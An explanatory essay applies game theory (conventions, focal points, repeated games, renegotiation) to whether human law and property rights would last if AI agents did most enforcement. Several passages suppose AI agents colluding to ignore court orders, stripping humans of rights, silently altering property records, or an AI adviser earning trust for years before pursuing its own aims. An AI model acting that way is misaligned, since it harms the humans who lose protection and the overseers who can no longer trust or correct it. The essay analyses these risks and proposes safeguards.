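# How durable human law would be if AI agents could renegotiate the rules among themselves

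## What a legal order is and why AI agents put its durability in question

A legal order is a set of public rules that people expect one another to follow and enforce, together with a recognised way of settling what the rules are, such as a parliament or a court. Enforcing a rule means making people worse off if they break it. Police, courts and soldiers do this as their job, but so does a bank when it closes a fraudster's account, or a merchant who stops dealing with a cheat. So far people have done nearly all of this work. AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and can deal with people and with other systems) may come to do much of it, along with much other work. Capable agents might then agree among themselves on different rules, and writers on AI disagree about whether the present legal order would last.

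Their arguments draw on game theory, the study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. One ordinary rule, which side of the road to drive on, is enough to introduce most of the terms.

### Keeping left in Sweden

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both drivers keep left or both keep right, and collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A driver who expects the other to keep left can only lose by keeping right. Game theorists call a pattern of conduct a Nash equilibrium when nobody gains by changing only their own part in it. Everyone keeping left is one equilibrium and everyone keeping right is another, and a driver can't tell from the danger of a collision which one the others will follow.

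The economist H. Peyton Young, in *The Economics of Convention* (1996), describes a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". It is one of several possible equilibria, and people keep it up because they expect everyone else to do so. For example, drivers don't need the threat of a fine to stay on the correct side of the road, because driving on the wrong side risks a crash. *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, a study of sanctions outside the law, uses this as its classic example of a rule with an automatic sanction.

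A focal point is the option that people converge on, among several that would all work, because it stands out to all of them. Keeping left stands out on English roads because each driver has seen that people generally do it and can assume that the others have seen it too, according to a passage that Collins quotes in *Spontaneous order*. Sometimes more than one option stands out. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, describes bargaining experiments in which two players had to agree within a time limit on how to divide a pile of chips or get nothing. When the chips were worth the same to both players, most pairs split them equally. When the players could cash their chips at different rates, splitting the chips equally and splitting the money equally were both natural answers, and pairs failed to agree much more often.

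Sweden shows how long a convention can outlive the reasons for it. The first Swedish ordinance on keeping left dates from 1734, according to Popular Science, and Swedes still kept left in the 1960s, when all their neighbours drove on the right. By then more than nine in ten of their cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Swedish drivers therefore sat next to the verge, with a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. Roesel (2017) studied this mismatch in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, and Popular Science reports his estimate that an earlier switch could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. The estimate relies on a synthetic control, a statistical model of what would have happened in Sweden under different conditions, so the exact number deserves some caution.

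A Swedish driver had no reason to move to the right alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trip is worth 2 to each driver when everyone keeps left, 3 when everyone keeps right, and −10 when two drivers choose different sides. A driver who moved to the right alone would go from 2 to −10. If a share *p* of the oncoming traffic has moved, keeping right is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average and keeping left is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 12/25, so a driver gains by moving over only if more than 48 per cent of the others can be expected to have moved already. Keeping left is therefore stable, even though everyone would be better off if all kept right.

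Besides the problem of coordination, the change faced public opposition. In a referendum in October 1955, 83 per cent of voters wanted to stay on the left. The Swedish parliament approved the change anyway in May 1963, and the government spent four years preparing for it. The preparations included a 32-page pamphlet in nine languages for every household and a pop song telling Swedes to keep to the right. The programme cost more than 2.6 billion kronor in 2020 money, according to Polis Network's *Changing direction overnight* (2020). At 4:50 on the morning of 3 September 1967, every vehicle on the road had to stop, cross to the right and wait until 5:00.

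David Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* reports that Sweden then had 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles. No police force could have forced that many vehicles to switch sides. The law worked mainly by moving the focal point. It gave every driver the same date and hour, and good reason to think that all the others had heard it too. The country had 157 reported accidents that day, far fewer than usual, partly because of traffic bans and lower speed limits. Afterwards, 57 per cent of Swedes viewed the change favourably.

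Young's general explanation for cases like this is that norms grow out of historical accident and accumulated precedent, not a society's choice. Once expectations have settled on a poor norm, it can be very hard to dislodge, and people may even come to see it as right and necessary. A rule's survival for centuries is therefore weak evidence that it serves people well, and there is little reason to expect it to disappear soon just because another rule would serve them better.

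### Obedience without a policeman

Most laws, unlike the rule about driving sides, can be broken for gain if nobody responds. A motorist can gain by jumping a queue, and a shopkeeper by hiding income from the tax office. Yet most people obey most laws on most days with no official watching.

Young names three mechanisms that hold norms in place, all of which bear on law. The first is plain coordination, as with driving sides or money. If everyone else takes gold, offering glass beads is a waste of time. The second is the prospect of disapproval or punishment from other people, many of whom hold no office. People scold queue-jumpers and shun those who break their word, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and researchers still debate why. The third is internalisation. Someone who has internalised a norm against littering will not litter even on an empty street, and a traveller who fails to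 tip in a city he will never visit again may think the worse of himself for it. Young adds that internalised norms are especially useful in large societies, where monitoring everyone is hard. He does not estimate how much each mechanism contributes.

An AI agent that has to deal with humans shares the motive to coordinate with them. Human disapproval would restrain it only as long as humans could withhold something it wanted. Its internalised norms would presumably be whatever its training had left in it.

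Neighbours can usually punish each other only if they meet again. Suppose two haulage firms' lorries meet every day at a one-lane bridge, where each can wait its turn or push in. If both wait, each firm gets 3 that day. If only one waits, the one that pushes in gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both push in, they jam the bridge and each gets 1. On any single day, a firm does better by pushing in whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two firms that met only once would both push in.

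Firms that meet daily are in a repeated game, where each party can reward or punish today's conduct later. Their choices depend on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a party values the next round compared with this one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). Suppose each firm waits until the other pushes in once, then pushes in every day after that. If both always wait, each gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A firm that pushes in today gets 5 now and 1 on every later day, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good whenever δ is ½ or more.

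A firm that values tomorrow at least half as much as today will therefore wait its turn without police on the bridge, provided it believes the threat. A firm that is about to close down will push in, and so will one that is about to open its own bridge, since it no longer cares what happens at the old one. Patience makes good order possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to push in every day, pushing in every day is also an equilibrium, however much they care about the future.

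### Law, rules and rights can part company

Someone who asks whether law would survive the arrival of capable AI agents may be asking whether there would be law at all, whether today's particular rules would stay in force, or whether a particular group, such as human beings, would keep its rights. People often treat these as one question, but the Swedish roads show that they can have different answers.

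On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The courts and the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, carried on, and every licensed driver and pedestrian had the same right to use the road as the day before. Suppose the Riksdag had also cancelled every foreigner's licence that morning. Sweden would still have had law, and everyone on the road would still have kept right, but foreigners would have lost the right to drive. Or suppose that parliament, police and courts had all vanished overnight. Drivers would have gone on keeping to one side to avoid crashes. Even if that rule had broken down, lorry drivers would still have been able to use the road because most people would have given way to them, though cyclists might have fared worse.

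Okinawa is an unusually clear real case. American occupation authorities switched driving there to the right-hand side of the road in 1945. The United States returned Okinawa to Japan in 1972, but Okinawans kept driving on the right for six more years, until the Japanese government changed the rule.

These distinctions limit what any one argument about AI can establish. A good argument that AI agents would want law does not by itself show that they would want this law, or that humans would have rights under it.

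### What AI agents could change

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes one version of this future, assuming that machines can produce every good and service or a close substitute. Owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income in developed countries, and workers have received most of the rest. Under full automation, the owners' share would rise towards 100 per cent. AI advisers would make the investment decisions, and a state or ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolt without popular support.

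Each of these changes weakens something the legal order now depends on. People whose work nobody needs cannot punish anyone by withholding it. Longreads' *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024) points out that AI systems cannot own anything under current law. They can still manage what others own, however, and a manager who understands the assets far better than the owner has considerable practical control over them. Enforcement may be the most vulnerable of the three, because a court order has little effect if the agents who should carry it out have agreed to ignore it.

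AI agents might also find it easier to change conventions. Swedes needed a parliament, four years of preparation and a great deal of money to switch the side of the road they drove on. Agents that could consult one another quickly and make believable promises might easily agree on a new rule and a starting time, without telling anyone else. How well they could do this is disputed. It also matters that there are many agents, because a single AI able to overpower everyone would have nobody to coordinate with and, as Guive Assadi concedes in *The case for AI property rights*, no practical reason to leave other people's property alone.

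With many agents, the legal order might simply persist. Humans and AIs would live under common rules, and humans would keep their property and their standing in court. The second possibility is exclusion, in which AIs keep law among themselves and drop the rights of humans. The third is that the order persists on paper while its content changes. Courts would still sit and title deeds would remain valid, but a series of lawful amendments, taxes and reinterpretations would leave humans with much less than they have now. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Dos Capital* that the heavy wealth taxes Trammell and Patel recommend are already a mild way of not respecting private property.

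Humans could also become relatively poor while keeping all their legal rights. Beren (2024) recalls in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that industrialists started with far less wealth than landowners but rapidly overtook them because factories brought higher returns than land. This did not require the landowners to lose their estates. A durable legal order would protect what people own, but not its importance in the economy.

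The dispute goes back at least to 2009, when the economist Robin Hanson argued in "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing a law with future robots matters more than sharing values with them, and that humans could live among far more capable machines as retirees do in a foreign country. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein later proposed, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that humans and AIs would have a reason to trade instead of attacking each other. Trammell and Patel's essay brought the matter to a wider audience, although they meant to explore how wealth would be distributed after full automation and took no position on whether property rights would survive it. Their conclusion, that nearly everything would end up with the people who were richest at the transition or with their heirs,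 depends on those rights surviving. Zvi listed this among the essay's unstated assumptions and said he would expect AIs at some point to take humans' property without consent or fair payment while respecting one another's. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who asked why anyone would treat human property law as a law of physics. Assadi holds that AIs with property would hesitate to rob humans for fear of being next, and he was still defending that view in February 2026 in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

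## Who enforces the law on the enforcers

When a court orders a bank to return a customer's money, a clerk at the bank has to make the transfer. If the bank refuses, bailiffs have to enforce the order, and if the bailiffs don't act, somebody has to discipline or replace them. Adding more enforcers to watch these people doesn't solve the problem, because the new enforcers could break the law too. Several economists answer that no final enforcer is needed, since the clerk, the bailiff and the judge each do their part because they expect the others to do theirs. If they are right, AI systems that take over these jobs will keep the legal system working only if they have similar expectations of one another, or some other reason to act in the same way.

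### Words on paper

In *The republic of beliefs*, Basu asks why laws have any effect when they are only words on paper. He is especially interested in developing countries, where people often complain that a law looks good on paper but nobody implements it. His model includes the politicians, judges and bureaucrats who are supposed to carry out the law as well as the citizens who are supposed to obey it, and all of them have their own interests. A law can still change what they do by acting as a focal point, as the announced date and hour did for Swedish drivers.

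*Laws and Authority*, by the economists Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), gives the fullest statement of the argument. It begins with the prisoners' dilemma, a textbook game in which two suspects get longer prison terms if both confess than if neither does. A judge is physically able to order any term, and the jailers can carry it out or refuse, whatever the law prescribes. The prison terms in the game therefore describe how judges and jailers are expected to behave, although neither appears in the game.

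Mailath and colleagues therefore imagine a "Game of Life" that includes every person, present and future, and everything each of them could do. Physical facts alone determine the results, so if enough people with enough strength try to lock a man up, they succeed. Buying weapons or gathering allies doesn't change this game, because both are moves within it. Passing a statute doesn't change it either, because a statute gives nobody a new move and alters no physical result. If people care only about physical results, and the statute tells them nothing new about the world, then everyone's best response to everyone else is the same after the vote as before it. Every Nash equilibrium that exists with the statute therefore existed without it. A legislature can't create a new equilibrium, but it can help people settle on an existing one.

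Suppose taxpayers, tax collectors, judges and prison wardens all act as if there were a 12.27 per cent income tax. A taxpayer who pays less goes to prison, and a warden who lets him out loses his job or goes to prison too. Nobody gains by acting differently, even if no legislature ever passed such a tax.

Mailath and colleagues give real cases of a whole society acting on a law that doesn't exist. Long after the United States took California from Mexico, people there still applied Mexican law. During the Second World War, American officials imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property despite the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the Supreme Court allowed it. For much of the twentieth century, a black man in large parts of the country could be hanged for telling a white man what he thought of him. A policeman who arrested the killers would have had trouble finding a prosecutor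 to charge them or a jury to convict. Conversely, nobody acted on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, which shops sold openly.

The imprisonment of Japanese Americans is especially relevant to human rights under AI enforcers. The Constitution's wording stayed the same, the courts kept operating, and most Americans' property was as safe as before. But Japanese Americans lost the Constitution's protection because the officials who were supposed to provide it each expected the others not to.

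The main objection is that people don't care only about physical results. Someone may feel guilty about breaking a law, or fear that God will punish him for it, and then a new statute does change his incentives. Mailath and colleagues accept this, and even describe such conditioning as one of the foundations of civilised societies, but they leave it out of their analysis. Their result about equilibria therefore holds only as far as conscience can be ignored. Their cases suggest that conscience is often not enough, since the shopkeepers of Connecticut and the judges who approved the imprisonments knew the law. The objection could matter more with AI agents, because developers have some control over what the agents care about.

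An experiment gives some support to the idea of law as a focal point. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler had people play a Hawk/Dove game, which resembles two drivers meeting at a junction where each wants to go first but a crash is worse for both than giving way. When a third party's message pointed to one of the equilibria, the players tended to reach it, although their interests conflicted and the message carried no penalty. This happened even when they could see that a random mechanical process had picked the message. People can evidently coordinate on an instruction without believing that its source has any right to give it. However, the players only had to avoid a collision, whereas enforcers often have to spend their own money punishing someone who wronged a stranger.

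### How a court keeps its authority

Mailath and colleagues define authority as the ability to influence what others do by what one says. An old Mafia boss can have a man killed even if he is too frail to hurt anyone. The subordinate who gets the order obeys because he expects other members to kill him if he doesn't, and they expect the same of one another. A court's authority works the same way, and Mailath and colleagues use the example of a speed limit to show how a court could lose it.

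Let *x* be the share of drivers who keep to the limit. A driver who keeps to it gets (*A* + 1)*x*, which represents the safety that other drivers' care provides. A driver who speeds gets the same safety, plus 1 for convenience, minus 2*x* for the risk of a fine. The risk rises with *x* because the police catch a speeder more easily when few others are speeding. A driver therefore does better by speeding if 1 − 2*x* is more than zero, which means fewer than half of drivers keep to the limit. Everyone speeding and nobody speeding are both equilibria.

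Now suppose some drivers are reckless. They value the convenience at 3 and speed whatever happens. The chance is one in four that a third of drivers are reckless and three in four that two thirds are. A prudent driver doesn't know which is true, but his own prudence is evidence that prudent drivers are common, so he raises the chance that only a third are reckless to two in five. Even if every prudent driver kept to the limit, he would expect only 7/15 of drivers to do so on average. That is just under half, so he speeds, and so does everyone else.

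A court that knows how many reckless drivers there are can help by announcing a limit only when they are the minority. Prudent drivers then know that two thirds of drivers will obey, so they obey too. But if the court values safety highly enough (*A* greater than 2), it will also be tempted to announce the limit when reckless drivers are the majority, because the roads would be safer if even a third of drivers slowed down. Once drivers expect the court to do this, they learn nothing from the announcement, and they all go back to speeding.

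A court can lose its authority by giving orders that too few people will follow. Mailath and colleagues think the Supreme Court faced this danger during World War II, when the government might have ignored a ruling against the imprisonment of Japanese Americans. A court that relied on AI enforcers would have the same problem if the enforcers were unwilling to act against one another. It could keep its authority by never making a ruling that they would ignore. Observers might then see everyone obeying the court and not notice that humans had stopped winning the cases that mattered.

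Authority can also move without any dispute. In a model by Mailath and colleagues, three people repeatedly choose between two actions. They all do best if everyone takes the better action, and each has a private hint about which it is. They follow the majority until it is wrong and one person disagreed with it. They then follow that person until he is wrong and the other two are right. If one person's hints are correct 90 per cent of the time and the others' 60 per cent, the model's formula gives the better-informed person authority about 77 per cent of the time and the majority about 19 per cent. If his hints are correct 99 per cent of the time, he has authority about 98 per cent of the time.

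If the well-informed person is an AI adviser, the model describes people handing over their decisions without changing any law. It assumes that all three want the same thing, so it makes sense for the others to defer to the adviser. Real people would have to worry about an adviser that wanted something else, gave excellent advice for years and then used the trust it had gained to pursue its own aims.

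### Why punish someone who cheated a stranger?

Customers and trading partners who punish a cheat usually lose something by doing so, so they need a reason to do it. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) look for one by imagining a market with no police, where one seller serves two buyers, A and B, who pay in advance for each purchase. Sometimes the seller can save money by cheating one of them on a delivery.

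In an invented example, the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 5.50, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Cheating A saves the seller 5.50. If only A stays away next time, the seller loses a profit of 4.50, which is worth 4.05 today, so cheating is profitable. If B also stays away, the seller loses 8.10, so delivering is more profitable. In general, with a price *P* and a delivery cost *c*, one boycotter is too few to deter cheating and two are enough when δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ).

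The two buyers also need to agree on what counts as cheating. A factory that keeps almost no parts in stock may regard a delivery three days late as a serious breach, while a wholesaler with a full warehouse may hardly notice. If B can't predict when A will feel cheated, B doesn't know when to join a boycott, and the seller doesn't know what to avoid. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a "common logic", an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. Their examples include English common law, village customs as elders explain them, and the United States Supreme Court. The institution must give a clear answer, but it needs no power to punish anyone. There must also be only one such institution, which they suggest is why an established legal system usually has a single supreme court.

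B still has to give up a purchase because of a wrong done to A. Suppose the goods cost 10 and are worth 15 to each buyer, and a seller who fears no punishment cheats each buyer one time in five. B's average gain from a purchase is then 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2, which B loses by joining a boycott. In return, B shows the seller and A that it will punish whatever the common logic classifies as wrongful, and the seller stops doing those things to both buyers. If the common logic covers everything that B would regard as cheating, B gains 3 in every later period, which is worth 27 today. If it covers only a share *r* of that cheating, the gain is worth 27*r*. B should therefore join if *r* is more than about 7 per cent. Hadfield and Weingast have A start the boycott and stay away for two periods without knowing whether B will join. If A thinks B has a one in two chance of joining, *r* has to be at least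 31 per cent for A to begin.

A patient buyer will thus support rules that cover only a small part of what it cares about, but no buyer, however patient, will support rules that cover none of it. Buyers' needs can also change, so each buyer watches for signs that the rules no longer suit the other. If B skips a boycott, A concludes that B has given up on the rules and will skip future boycotts too. A then stops boycotting, and the seller goes back to cheating both. A buyer that still benefits from the rules therefore has a reason to join every boycott, even when it doesn't care about the particular case.

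The rules don't have to protect everyone, though. Hadfield and Weingast consider adding a third buyer, a peasant whose boycott the other two don't need. Their model would then allow a law that treats cheating as wrongful only if the victim belongs to the elite. That law would leave the peasant unprotected but be as stable as before.

Humans could end up in the peasant's position if AI agents did most of the buying and selling. Losing all its AI customers would ruin a seller, but losing only its human customers might make little difference. AI agents might still keep the existing rules, including those that protect humans, because a replacement would be hard to agree on or because they feared being the next to lose protection. But they would no longer have to protect humans to get human help in punishing cheats.

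AI agents might also have less use for courts. Hadfield and Weingast point out that traders who already agreed on what counts as cheating wouldn't need an outside institution to tell them. Many copies of one AI model, with the same information, might come close to this. Agents from rival developers, working for different owners, would have more to disagree about, and human law could still be a convenient common logic for them as long as it was quick enough and covered the disputes they had.

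### One ruler and two groups

Rulers can break the law too, and a court can't imprison a ruler whom the army obeys. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. Respecting the limits on their power has to be in officials' own interest, which depends on whether different groups would act together against them if they overstepped those limits. He applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, among other cases.

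An example with invented numbers shows how the same society could protect everyone or exploit some of its members. A ruler gets 5 a year from ordinary taxes, and two groups of citizens, A and B, are each left with 10. The ruler can take another 3 from B and give 1 of it to A in return for not resisting. Resisting costs a group 1. The ruler can survive resistance from one group, but if both resist, he loses his office and doesn't get the money.

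| What happens that year | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler respects both groups' property | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| He takes from B and nobody resists | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| He takes from B and only B resists | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| He takes from B and both groups resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If A cared only about this year, it would accept its share and get 11 instead of helping B and getting 9. It has a reason to help only if it may need B later. Suppose both groups normally resist any seizure, but if A ever accepts a share, B will never defend A again, and the ruler will take 3 from each group every year. By accepting, A gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later year. Helping B is at least as good as accepting when 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which holds when the discount factor δ is at least 0.4. B has the same reason to help A. A ruler who expects them to help each other leaves both alone, so neither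 has to fight.

In another equilibrium, the ruler takes from B every year and shares the money with A. B puts up with the loss because it expects no help, and resisting alone would leave it with 6 instead of 7. A gets 11, more than it would if the ruler respected everyone's property, and the ruler gets 7 instead of 5, so neither wants to go back. The ruler also has a reason to keep paying A, since the two groups might otherwise start defending each other again. All of this could happen while a constitution guaranteeing everyone's property was in force.

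If A consists of AIs and B of humans, much depends on whether the AIs could ever need human help. If they could stop the ruler by themselves, they would have no reason to fear that humans would abandon them later. They would lose 2 by helping humans and gain nothing, unless they cared about humans for some other reason or worried about the example they were setting for one another.

A ruler with an army of obedient machines would endanger both groups. He would keep his office even if everyone resisted, so the 0 in the bottom row of the table would become 7 or more. The groups could no longer protect each other, however loyal they were, and A could not rely on being paid either.

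### Replacing people who can refuse

Human rulers have always needed helpers. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) regards a leader's temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem in politics. A king who needs his captains for the next war has a good reason to reward them with land for fighting the last one. If he could fight the next war with machines, he would no longer have that reason, and he could take the land back whenever he wanted.

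Soldiers and police can also refuse unlawful orders, and it matters whether they decide separately. Suppose an unlawful order needs at least 800 of 1,000 soldiers to carry it out, and each soldier has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, about 700 will obey, and the chance of reaching 800 is practically nil. If the soldiers were instead 1,000 copies of one AI model that had the same chance of refusing but all made the same decision, the order would have a 70 per cent chance of success. The real difference would be smaller, because human soldiers watch one another before deciding and so aren't fully independent. If the model were certain to refuse, the copies would be a better safeguard than human soldiers.

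Most enforcement of property law consists of keeping records. A land registry records who owns a house, and a bank records who owns the money in an account. Anyone who wants to cheat an owner by changing the records needs help from the people who keep them, and some of those people may object or tell a journalist. If AI systems kept the records and checked one another's work, someone who controlled all of them could change the entries without human help, and so could the systems themselves if they agreed to. Using different systems under separate control would make this harder, because each would have to be subverted or persuaded separately.

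AI trading partners would be harder for any one person to control, because they would work for many owners. Each would still have to decide whether to deal with a firm that had cheated a human. An agent whose only task was to get the lowest price would keep buying from the cheat. Its owner could tell it to join boycotts, but would then pay higher prices while other people got most of the benefit. The two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model avoid this problem only because it takes both of them to deter the seller. With thousands of buyers, each might reasonably think its own purchase made no difference.

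### Obeying without fear of punishment

All these arguments assume that enforcers act for gain. But many people obey the law because they think it is legitimate, meaning that those who make and apply it have a right to be obeyed. In research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, the best-known defender of this explanation, people who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, regardless of how much they feared punishment. Hadfield and Weingast don't assume that people see the law as legitimate, because they want to explain how a legal order could hold without that belief. This makes their result stronger, but it leaves out something that probably makes real legal orders more durable than the one in their model.

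Legitimacy could help humans as long as humans held some of the enforcement posts. A guard who thinks a seizure of property is wrong may refuse to take part even if he would lose his job. But a widespread human belief that human law is legitimate wouldn't give AI enforcers any reason to uphold that law. They would have to share the belief or have a disposition with the same effect.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. This disposition would address the gap that Mailath and colleagues left when they set conscience aside. If an agent avoids an act because it is illegal, a new statute changes what the agent will do, regardless of what it expects other agents to do. A law could then create an equilibrium that hadn't existed before.

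Not every agent would need the disposition. In the speed-limit example, a prudent driver, who obeys out of fear, keeps to the limit if more than half of the others do. Suppose just over half of all drivers are AI systems that never break the limit, on principle, and the rest are prudent. Each prudent driver then does better to slow down whatever the other prudent drivers do, so everyone speeding is no longer an equilibrium. This wouldn't work on reckless drivers, who gain 3 from speeding and can never lose more than 2. An agent with a great deal to gain from taking human property might be like them.

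An agent that obeys the law needs a way to tell what the law is. A law-following guard at a wartime camp for Japanese Americans could have read the constitutional guarantee of due process and opened the gates, or deferred to the courts and kept them shut. If agents follow their own reading of the law, they may disagree with one another and with the courts, and the coordination that makes law useful could break down. If they follow the courts, they protect humans only as well as the courts' judgements and the statutes behind them do.

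Someone also has to keep the agents law-abiding. A developer that can train an agent to obey the law can probably retrain it to make exceptions. The agent's obedience is therefore a safeguard against the developer only if outsiders can inspect the training and block changes to it.

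## Which threats survive when the parties can renegotiate

The two haulage firms that share a one-lane bridge kept order without police because each threatened that if the other pushed in once, it would push in every day from then on. Each firm gets 3 a day if both wait and 1 if both push in, while a firm that pushes in alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, the threat deters any firm with a discount factor δ of at least ½. But the firms can telephone each other after a breach, and by then both would rather drop the threat than carry it out.

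### A threat that neither side wants to carry out

Game theorists call the threat of permanent breakdown the grim strategy. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives a version in which even the player who first broke the rule keeps breaking it forever. The threat is credible by the usual test, which is that the plan be subgame-perfect, meaning that no single player would gain by departing from it at any point, even after a breach. Once both firms push in every day, a firm that waited alone would get 0 instead of 1, so neither will stop on its own.

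The firms could still agree not to carry out the threat. If δ is 0.9, permanent breakdown is worth 10 to each firm and a return to waiting is worth 30. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who believe they can sustain cooperation won't give it up just because one of them cheated once. But a firm that expects to be forgiven gets 5 today and 3 a day afterwards if it pushes in. That is worth 32, so it pushes in, and it has the same reason to do so again the next day.

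Ray (2006), in lecture notes titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes players who agree on a plan and then "turn off all conversation", so that nobody can suggest ignoring a breach. He uses a two-round game to show what happens when they can't turn it off. The best joint choice gives each player 4, but either could get 5 by departing from it. Two other joint choices are stable by themselves, one giving each player 3 and the other 1. The players can therefore agree to take the 4 first, followed by the 3 if both comply and the 1 if either doesn't. A cheat who cares equally about both rounds would gain 1 and lose 2, so both comply and get 7 each in total. If they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the 3 whatever happened in the first. Nothing then deters cheating in the first round, so the best they can do is take the 3 twice, for a total of 6 each.

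Much of the theory of repeated games rests on threats of this kind. Its best-known result, the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. At the bridge that minimum is 1, because a firm that always pushes in never gets less. The firms could sustain equal treatment, but also an arrangement in which both wait on even days and only firm B waits on odd days. Firm A would then average about 4 and firm B about 1.5, and B would accept this because the alternative was 1. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that over any finite stretch of play the theory rules out almost no observable behaviour. The theory can therefore explain how a legal order holds together, but not why people have that particular order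 or whether it is fair.

### Penance

Farrell and Maskin asked how many of these arrangements would survive if the players could renegotiate after every round. A plan specifies what the players will do after every possible history. If both players would be worse off after one history than after another, they will respond to the worse history by agreeing to act as if the better one had occurred. A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and contains no such pair of histories. The grim strategy fails this test because it offers both firms 30 before a breach and 10 after it. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same basic definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*.

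A threat can survive renegotiation if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose firm A pushes in. The next day, A has to wait while B pushes in, and after that both wait as before. If A refuses, the punishment starts again the following day. With δ at 0.9, the punishment leaves A with 27 and B with 32. Each would get 30 if B forgave the breach, so B will insist on the punishment.

The plan works only if the penance deters the breach and A would rather do the penance than put it off. If A pushes in, it gets 5 and then 0 over the two days. If it waits, it gets 3 each day, so it waits if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ ⅔. If A refuses the penance, it gets 1 today, because both firms push in, but it delays the return to 3 a day. A therefore does better to accept a penance of *T* days if 3δ^*T* ≥ 1. A longer penance deters the breach more strongly, but A is less willing to accept it.

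| Days of penance | Lowest δ that deters a breach | Lowest δ at which the breaker accepts the penance | Lowest δ that meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Two days is the best fixed length here, but a public lottery can do better. If A serves one day for certain and a second with a probability of two thirds, both conditions hold even when δ is exactly ½, the same threshold as for permanent breakdown. This agrees with van Damme's proof in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that, in repeated prisoners' dilemmas like this one, renegotiation does not raise the patience that mutual cooperation requires.

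If the firms could pay each other, penance would turn into paying damages. A day of penance costs A 3 and brings B an extra 2, so both would prefer to wait that day and have A pay B an amount between 2 and 3. But A gained 2 by pushing in and pays a day later, so if δ is 0.9, a settlement below about 2.22 would leave A better off than if it had obeyed the rule. B's right to punish A therefore protects B only if B bargains well enough to get at least that much.

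Damages can also replace the boycotts in Hadfield and Weingast's market. In the invented example, a buyer pays 10 for goods worth 15 to it, and delivery costs the seller 5.50. A one-period boycott by one buyer was too weak to deter cheating. It also costs both sides money, so the seller could offer a discount to end it early. Suppose the cheated buyer instead refuses to pay for anything until the seller has delivered one order free. The free order costs the seller 10 in lost revenue, worth 9 today, which is more than the 5.50 it saved by cheating. The buyer gains 15 from that order instead of the usual 5, so it has no wish to waive it.

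This works because the seller wants to keep the customer. If the seller earned only 0.50 on each of the buyer's orders, all of the buyer's future business would be worth 4.50 to it today. It would do better to cheat and save the 5.50, even if it lost that buyer for good. A human customer of a business that mostly served AI agents might be in that position.

### Where renegotiation does more damage

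At the bridge, the victim can punish the breaker and profit from it on the same day. Farrell and Maskin found that a much narrower range of agreements survives renegotiation when punishing is expensive. In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they produce more. They can earn a combined profit of 1 by limiting production. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split that gave each of them something, but with renegotiation, a split lasts only if each firm gets more than a ninth.

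The limit comes from the punishment, in which a firm floods the market while its rival produces nothing. If the firm produces 4/3 units, the price falls to 2/3 and the firm earns 8/9, while the rival could earn at most 1/9 by resuming production. To hold the rival below 1/9, the firm would have to produce more and earn less than 8/9. A firm that got more than 8/9 under the agreement would rather forgive its rival than do that, so its threat wouldn't deter a rival with so small a share. When the firms compete by setting prices, hurting the rival without losing money is even harder, and each firm needs almost a third of the profit.

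Sometimes no cooperation survives. Farrell and Maskin consider a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1 and both players get nothing if they choose the same thing. By taking turns to win, the players would average ½ each instead of the ⅓ they get from choosing at random. But whatever a punisher does, the offender can earn at least as much by replying well, so the only renegotiation-proof outcome is the one they would reach in a single meeting. Games like this are rare. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof arrangement that no other outcome would improve on for both of them.

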